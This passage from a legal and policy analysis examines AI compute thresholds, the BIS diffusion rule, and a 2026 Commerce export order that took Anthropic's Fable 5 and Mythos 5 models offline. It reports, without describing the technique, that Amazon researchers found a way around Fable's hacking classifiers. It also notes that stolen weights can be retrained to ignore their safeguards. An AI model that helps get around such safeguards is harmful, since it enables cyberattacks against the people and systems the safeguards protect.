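| Duty | Report training plans, safety test results and protection of the weights | Get a licence, unless an exception applied |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
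| End | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |

The Commerce Department was responsible for both the executive order's reporting requirement and the diffusion rule. BIS proposed a rule for the order's reports in 2024 but never finalized it. Crossing the threshold had very different consequences under the two measures. A developer covered by the order had to submit information but could release its model as it liked. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would review any licence application for the weights with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

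BIS divided countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. A small group of close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost nothing. Each country in the large middle group could import up to 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, between 2025 and 2027, and could double that allowance by signing an agreement with Washington.

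Fifty thousand H100s could train a model past 10^26 operations in about two months, so BIS also barred approved data-centre companies from training such models outside the allied countries without permission. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the companies could still fine-tune one there using up to a quarter of the original training operations.

The exceptions for weights were broad. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies based in the United States and allied countries could send weights to most of the world without a licence. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open model, even if trained with more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.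 That was sensible, since restricting a closed model does little good when anyone can download a better one.

BIS did not copy the lower threshold for biological models, although it listed chemical and biological weapons first among the dangers. A model trained on genetic data using 10^24 operations would have required a report under the executive order but no licence under entry 4E091.

### Why officials count operations

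A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Compute also suits an export office, which already tracks chip shipments. Research on scaling had found that models improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute, data and parameters (weights), so a large training run was a reasonable sign that a model might have new abilities.

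The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate held for the three years after October 2023, developers could match the performance of a 10^26 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations by October 2026. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), describes the same trend in costs, with an ability becoming cheaper for others to reproduce once one developer has demonstrated it.

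DeepSeek's V3 is a strong model trained with far less compute than the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. DeepSeek then built R1, which rivalled the best American models at mathematics, on top of V3.

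The 40-bit encryption limit became stricter every year as computers got faster, whereas a fixed compute limit becomes looser in one way and stricter in another. A model of a given ability can eventually be trained with less compute than the limit, while more ordinary commercial models exceed it as companies spend more on training. Regulators then receive more paperwork about models that may be harmless and less about low-compute models that may be dangerous.

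Some harmful systems need very little compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that the Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of parameters on small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training a system to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

These examples are only limited evidence against the threshold, because the executive order was mainly about general-purpose models that could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction or mount powerful cyberattacks, and a drone's targeting software helps with neither. Gupta and Reddie's chemistry example is a stronger objection. Researchers have shown that a drug-discovery system can be used to design thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Someone would still have to make the compounds, but such a model could be trained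 with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the biological threshold of 10^23 wouldn't cover it either.

### When did the diffusion rule end?

Sources give different dates for the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported in May 2025 that BIS had rescinded the rule, but the Commerce Department had only issued a press release. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the department wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

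The rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted Felice Laird, a consultant who used to work at the department, as saying "Either fix it or don't." Laird would have advised companies to follow the rules as published. Exporters even asked whether BIS was still enforcing the separate 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies. BIS had to issue guidance that it was, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

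According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. GAO decided in May 2026 that the promise not to enforce was such a rule. It found that the planned rescission was not final because the department had not taken the steps needed to complete it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The diffusion rule was still in the regulations, unenforced, when the department issued its export order on Anthropic's models that June. BIS published the formal rescission on 19 November 2026, in its rule on remote data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the old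 rule, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and worldwide control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The control on weights was in the regulations for 22 months, but no company ever had to apply for a licence under it.

### Did a vague harm let the aim drift?

Gupta and Reddie argue that the diffusion rule was easy to abandon because the government had never defined the harm it was trying to prevent. Officials mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but they measured compute, and no agreed test connected the two. Anyone could therefore argue for moving or dropping the threshold without showing that the danger had changed. The debate shifted to which companies and countries should get computing infrastructure, and American competitiveness replaced security as the main concern.

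The government's explanation for dropping the rule supports them. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a replacement that would ensure "American AI dominance". Those are reasons to simplify a rule about chips, but they have no bearing on whether a copied model could help someone make a weapon. In the same week, President Trump was in the Gulf announcing AI deals. One agreement would give the United Arab Emirates access to advanced chips, and the Emiratis would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. They also promised to prevent diversion, which is a security condition, but the investment is unrelated to the risk.

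Competitiveness was part of the rule from the start, so the account of a drift is too simple. When the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the government had a duty to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". Carnegie describes the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other countries. The offer to double a country's chip allowance in return for an agreement invited bargaining, although the agreements would have been about technology security.

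A precise definition of harm might not have stopped the bargaining either. Key length was a very good measure of how hard a message was to break, and the Clinton administration still granted licences for 56-bit encryption in exchange for commitments to key recovery. But a clear definition lets outsiders tell when officials have moved a threshold for reasons other than harm. Gupta and Reddie propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models, regularly test for dangerous abilities and that officials use the results to update the limits. They accept that developers could optimise their models for the tests, and that companies with privileged access to the testers would have an advantage.

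Their argument fits the control on weights less well than any other part of the rule. Safety tests on a model are of little use once someone has copied its weights, because that person has the model's abilities without paying for the training and can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The executive order had already asked developers how they protected their weights, so requiring protection abroad was only a small extension. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the framework as a way to reduce those risks and stressed the growing importance of keeping weights secure.

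Many of the rule's details do fit the aim of preventing theft. Companies using the exception for weights had to keep them on dedicated machines, vet staff and limit how much data could leave through any connection. If a connection's normal traffic was enough to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict access to a narrow, well-secured interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. Selling access to a model over the Internet needed no licence, because the customer never receives the weights.

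A licence requirement wouldn't stop a thief, and these conditions didn't apply to a laboratory that kept its weights in the United States, where most of the best weights were. The three groups of countries also fit the risk imperfectly. An American company could store weights in its own data centre in Portugal without a licence, but a Portuguese company next door with equally good security could not, because Portugal wasn't on the list of close allies. BIS could fairly say that it trusted American owners more and could punish them more easily, but the distinction also gave American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

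The exemption for publication is harder to explain by risk alone. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could post them online without one for everyone, including the Chinese army. Officials had other reasons to allow this. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 government report that the executive order called for, recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. The encryption cases had also shown that requiring a licence to publish code was likely to be challenged in court.

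On balance, BIS copied the 10^26 threshold into a rule with mixed aims, and the rule's control on model weights was the part closest to the original safety aim. That control disappeared along with the chip quotas, which had caused most of the complaints.

### Laws that still use compute thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained on more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

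The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it. Evidence about a model can therefore override the number in either direction, which goes some way towards what Gupta and Reddie want.

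None of these laws requires a licence to export a model, but they require developers to identify which of their models exceed a threshold, and an export office could use that information.

### The EU's threshold as a trade barrier

American officials have attacked the European rules for their effect on trade. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing its draft code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with their duties. That August, President Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries that regulated American technology companies through digital taxes or laws on online services and markets. He did not name the AI Act, but the threat showed that the administration was willing to use chip controls to fight foreign regulation. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs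 to looser European digital rules.

The complaint has some basis. When European negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both American. France, Germany and Italy had been arguing against binding rules for such models, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral, and a threshold that covered only foreign products would serve that aim.

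The threshold applies equally to European and Chinese developers, however, and several have since trained models near or above it. The stated risk also explains reasonably well why the threshold was set where it was, since regulators understood the abilities of the most capable models of 2023 least. If the EU had wanted to protect Mistral, the obvious way would have been to raise the threshold as Mistral's models grew, but the Commission left it at 10^25 when it proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. It did propose delaying other parts of the Act, but European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a delay as well.

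California's law weakens the trade argument further, because it imposes similar duties on many of the same companies in their home state. The Trump administration objects to that law too, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration seems to object to the safety duties themselves, and calling them a trade barrier lets it use tariffs against the European ones.

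## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to a commercial AI model for the first time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the company's two newest models. The government did not use a compute threshold or any other published number to impose the restriction. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and the Commerce Department lifted the requirement 18 days later.

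### From release to recall

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April. Mythos could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to use in repairing their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this programme, Glasswing, grew from 12 partners to include about 40 more American software companies and then a list of 111 organisations, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the episode reportedly damaged its standing with national security officials.

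On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

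An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check who was foreign. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

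Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that the classifier blocks the technique found by Amazon more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, that let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

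### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter that cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security before it writes a permanent rule. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

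The Act allows an interim control to take the form of a notice to a single company, so the letter itself was not irregular. But the power covers technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He was describing the usual practice for is-informed letters, which doesn't settle whether section 4817 requires more.

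The other power, at 15 C.F.R. 744.22 in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited this risk. He gave no facts to support it, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

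Neither power requires officials to say how capable a model must be before it needs a licence. Anthropic therefore had no standard to meet to get the order withdrawn, and the four members of Congress asked what the criteria for withdrawal would be. The order's terms kept it in force until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

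### Is access to a hosted model an export?

In the 1990s, a foreign customer who bought American encryption software received a copy of it. A foreign customer of Fable 5 sends requests to a computer run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners and gets back answers, but never receives the model's weights.

BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Many companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power. Even the November 2026 rule on remote data centres requires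 licences for supplying chips, not for renting them out.

The government has two possible responses. One is that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that explained how to build one might therefore need a licence. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole and did not identify any kind of answer or any controlled item. To justify a ban on all use on this basis, he would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

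The other answer relies on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that BIS doesn't treat potential access alone as a release of technology. The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work back from a finished program to something like its source code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover finished programs. Distillation can copy some of a model's ability, so the argument has some force as policy. But it takes a great many questions, and limits on suspicious accounts would address it far more precisely than a ban that also covers a Canadian asking a single question.

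Lawyers disagreed about the strength of the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had previously treated published code as protected speech.

### Does the deemed-export rule reach users?

Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer on a work visa is a foreign person, while citizens and permanent residents are not. The rule covers only technology and source code. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the technology. A German student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay learns nothing about how the model works. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and a user of Fable doesn't see the model at all.

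So the rule probably covers some of Anthropic's staff but almost none of its customers. The restriction on staff was therefore the legally strongest part of the order, but it was also the least helpful because, as Rozenshtein noted, it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. They still needed a licence to use the version with more safeguards for another four days.

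### Why did a rule about named countries cover every foreigner?

The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds so broadly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that companies had usually received is-informed letters about dealings with particular buyers.

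The order's nationality rule was a poor filter for danger. Christakis (2026) points out in *The Anthropic episode* that it did not restrict an American cybercriminal but shut out a French engineer defending a hospital. Officials could argue that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a third country. But Anthropic was already blocking users from adversary countries, and an officer who can pose as a Brazilian could also pose as an American to get around the order.

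Christakis offers a better explanation: officials wanted the models offline for everyone but had no direct legal means of ordering that. Export law can restrict foreigners' access to technology, but it offers no obvious basis for stopping Americans from using an American product at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat from abroad and exempts informational materials. The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for making companies produce things. The testing in President Trump's 2 June executive order on advanced models was voluntary. Officials could impose a licence requirement for foreigners immediately, and because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, it had the same effect as a recall.

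Later reporting supports this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to come down. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials had used export powers to take a product off the domestic market.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic did not sue over the export order, though it was already fighting the government in court in a separate case. It had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to go public. Nvidia is in a similar position over the chip tariff.

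An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint argued that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

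The government restored Fable 5 eight days after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No ruling seems to have been reported since. A judge could dismiss the case as moot unless Legion can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again. If the case is dismissed as moot, no court will have decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

### A grave risk or a grudge?

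Officials said the danger was serious and Anthropic wouldn't deal with it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The White House said it had spent hours trying to persuade the company. Bessent told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision," Digital Today reported. Another official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

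Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. When it tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the one sample attack in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting the company. According to Christakis, the *New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

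Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what someone else might obtain with a better technique. Officials had reason to worry about that, because Anthropic itself described the model underneath Fable 5 as the most capable hacking model in existence. Anthropic replied that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours without finding a bypass that worked broadly. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first round of changes. Both statements come from interested parties, and CAISI's own findings would help settle the matter.

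Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. If so, any evaluation of Amazon's report took about a day, since Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so part of the case was older than Amazon's report. That helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never on general sale. Doubts about who its vetted partners were might be a reason to take Mythos 5 away from them, but a flaw in Fable's safeguards is not.

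### The Pentagon dispute

Critics attributed the export order to a grudge because the administration had tried to punish Anthropic a few months earlier. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

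After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, the first for an American company.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three actions. Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. In a separate case in September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that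 court to reconsider.

Lin's findings concern February and March, so they show how the administration had treated the company but not why Lutnick wrote his letter in June. Hegseth connected the two, writing after the export order that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not seriously afraid of the model and were using regulation to hurt a company they disliked.

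Several facts count against that reading. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had been working to repair relations with Anthropic. Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order, which lasted less than three weeks. Within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to hold back a new model. Most of the evidence fits a hurried reaction to a real worry, though the feud probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances.

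The critics' best argument concerns the treatment of other models. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the "bar that Mythos set". Anthropic had compared what the models did in Amazon's test, while the official was comparing their full abilities, so both could be right. But officials had never published the bar. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard and, if it had, requested the results.

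### Discretionary licensing, with a bar nobody could see

The order required a licence without any published threshold, so it is discretionary licensing, unlike the chip tariff and the 10^26 rule, in which officials reused an existing number for another purpose. The closest earlier cases are the letters BIS sent in 2025 about Nvidia's H20 chip and about exports of chip design software and ethane. Officials later treated those restrictions as something to bargain over with China. There is no sign that in this case they offered China or anyone else access to Fable 5 in return for a trade concession.

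Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, quick reports of serious bypasses and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Most of this bears directly on the cyber risk, so it isn't bargaining in the way that a share of Nvidia's revenue was. But the promises go well beyond the flaw that prompted the order. Bove reports that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, which is a much broader test than whether a safeguard works.

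In the 1990s, the Clinton administration used export licences to encourage key recovery without requiring it by law. The executive order of 2 June similarly made testing before release voluntary and ruled out a mandatory licence, and ten days later Lutnick's letter gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. Unlike key recovery, testing addresses the stated risk, because it can find a weakness like the one Amazon reported.

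### Did officials use Anthropic's own warnings?

Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, and when it launched Fable 5 it wrote that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. These statements raise the question of whether the company made the case against itself.

The published parts of the letter don't quote or cite these statements. Officials pointed to Amazon's report, and Kessler said the government makes its own assessments. But the warnings mattered indirectly. The official's "bar" was Mythos, whose abilities the public knew about mainly because Anthropic had described them. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubted much of the legal reasoning, thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding of a military-intelligence risk "a factual basis in public record". If the government had needed to defend the order in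 court, Anthropic's own announcements would have been some of its best evidence.

Court records show that the government used Anthropic's public statements against the company in the Pentagon dispute. The file it submitted to justify its measures includes a long essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI and an interview he gave to the *New York Times*. The government told the court that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It used the statements as evidence that the company was disloyal, not that its model was dangerous.

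In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated this position on the night of the shutdown and said that the order met none of the company's conditions.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

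On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

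The delay of GPT-5.6 is arguably a more important precedent than the order on Fable 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a formal letter with legal citations that a customer could challenge. It appears to have sent OpenAI no order, which would have left a court nothing to review. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the delay that the policy was not aimed only at Anthropic.

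People with very different politics concluded that the government had in effect created a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework that officials finalised in August, and kept secret, voluntary "in name only". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had predicted this when Trump signed the June order wrote that the prediction had come true.

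No rule requires developers to ask permission, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process. After seeing a rival lose its best product in an afternoon, other developers will probably cooperate.

In some ways this is worse for a developer than a formal licence. A company that applies to export a chip can check its product against a published limit and expect a written decision. In June a developer with a new model could not know whether it needed approval, what test it would face or how long an answer would take. The critics mostly do not object to the government being able to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress would have Congress give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and Rozenshtein also wanted Congress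 to set standards and a process.

### Allied reactions

The order cut off allied governments and companies without notice. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, although it had helped check Fable's safeguards before the launch. French politicians from the far right to the far left called for more independence from American technology. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners. A former American official told the *New York Times* that it was "absurd" to allow advanced chips to go to China while barring a Canadian in the United States from using a leading model.

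Christakis, who is based in Grenoble, thought that Europeans were wrong to see a "kill switch" aimed at them, because Americans lost the models too. That is convincing about Washington's intent, but an ally planning its cyber defences also has to consider what could happen. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence and that the producing country can now withdraw it within days. They advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a reserve and pool computing power with their neighbours. Korean chipmakers likewise looked for other suppliers after Japan tightened its licensing in 2019.

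### Emil Michael and the encryption precedent

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was asked in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and said the government had put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to pull back the model.

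Michael had negotiated with Amodei over the Pentagon contract and wrote the memorandum behind the supply-chain designation. He did not issue the export order, so his remarks don't prove what Lutnick intended. But by then he was a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for its relations with the developers. In that post, he publicly endorsed the aim of keeping companies in line, which is different from keeping a hacking tool away from foreign intelligence services.

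Encryption is an apt but not reassuring precedent. Export licences gave the US government influence over software companies for most of the 1990s, but a published limit let those companies know they could export products with keys of up to 40 bits. No AI developer could get that assurance in June 2026.

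## How the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks could be reused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a frontier safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials were worried about hacking. They would have struggled to use Anthropic's framework as their standard because it does not appear to contain a threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks do, so officials could have quoted them in an order against either company.

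### What the companies promise

The latest texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Their biological and cyber thresholds, slightly simplified, are:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain them and use them | Filters requests, vets users who need exemptions and protects the weights |
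| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Applies protections at least as strong to more uses, and tells policymakers about the most worrying routes |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Meets its High standard for security, and for safeguards before release |
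| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Meets its High standard for security, for release and for large-scale internal use |
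| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them, without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Releases the model only after accepting a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) |
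| Google, cyber, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | The same |

All of these thresholds are qualitative. Anthropic's first is whether a model can "significantly help" someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Its second involves a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet give much advance detail about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

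The companies also measure the help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with something like the best models of 2023. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

These thresholds measure what a model can do before safeguards are applied, which matters most for reuse. When a model crosses one, the company has committed to protective work, after which it may release the model. Google calls the remaining danger "residual risk" and bases its release decision on it. A government that banned a model for crossing a threshold would skip the assessment of residual risk.

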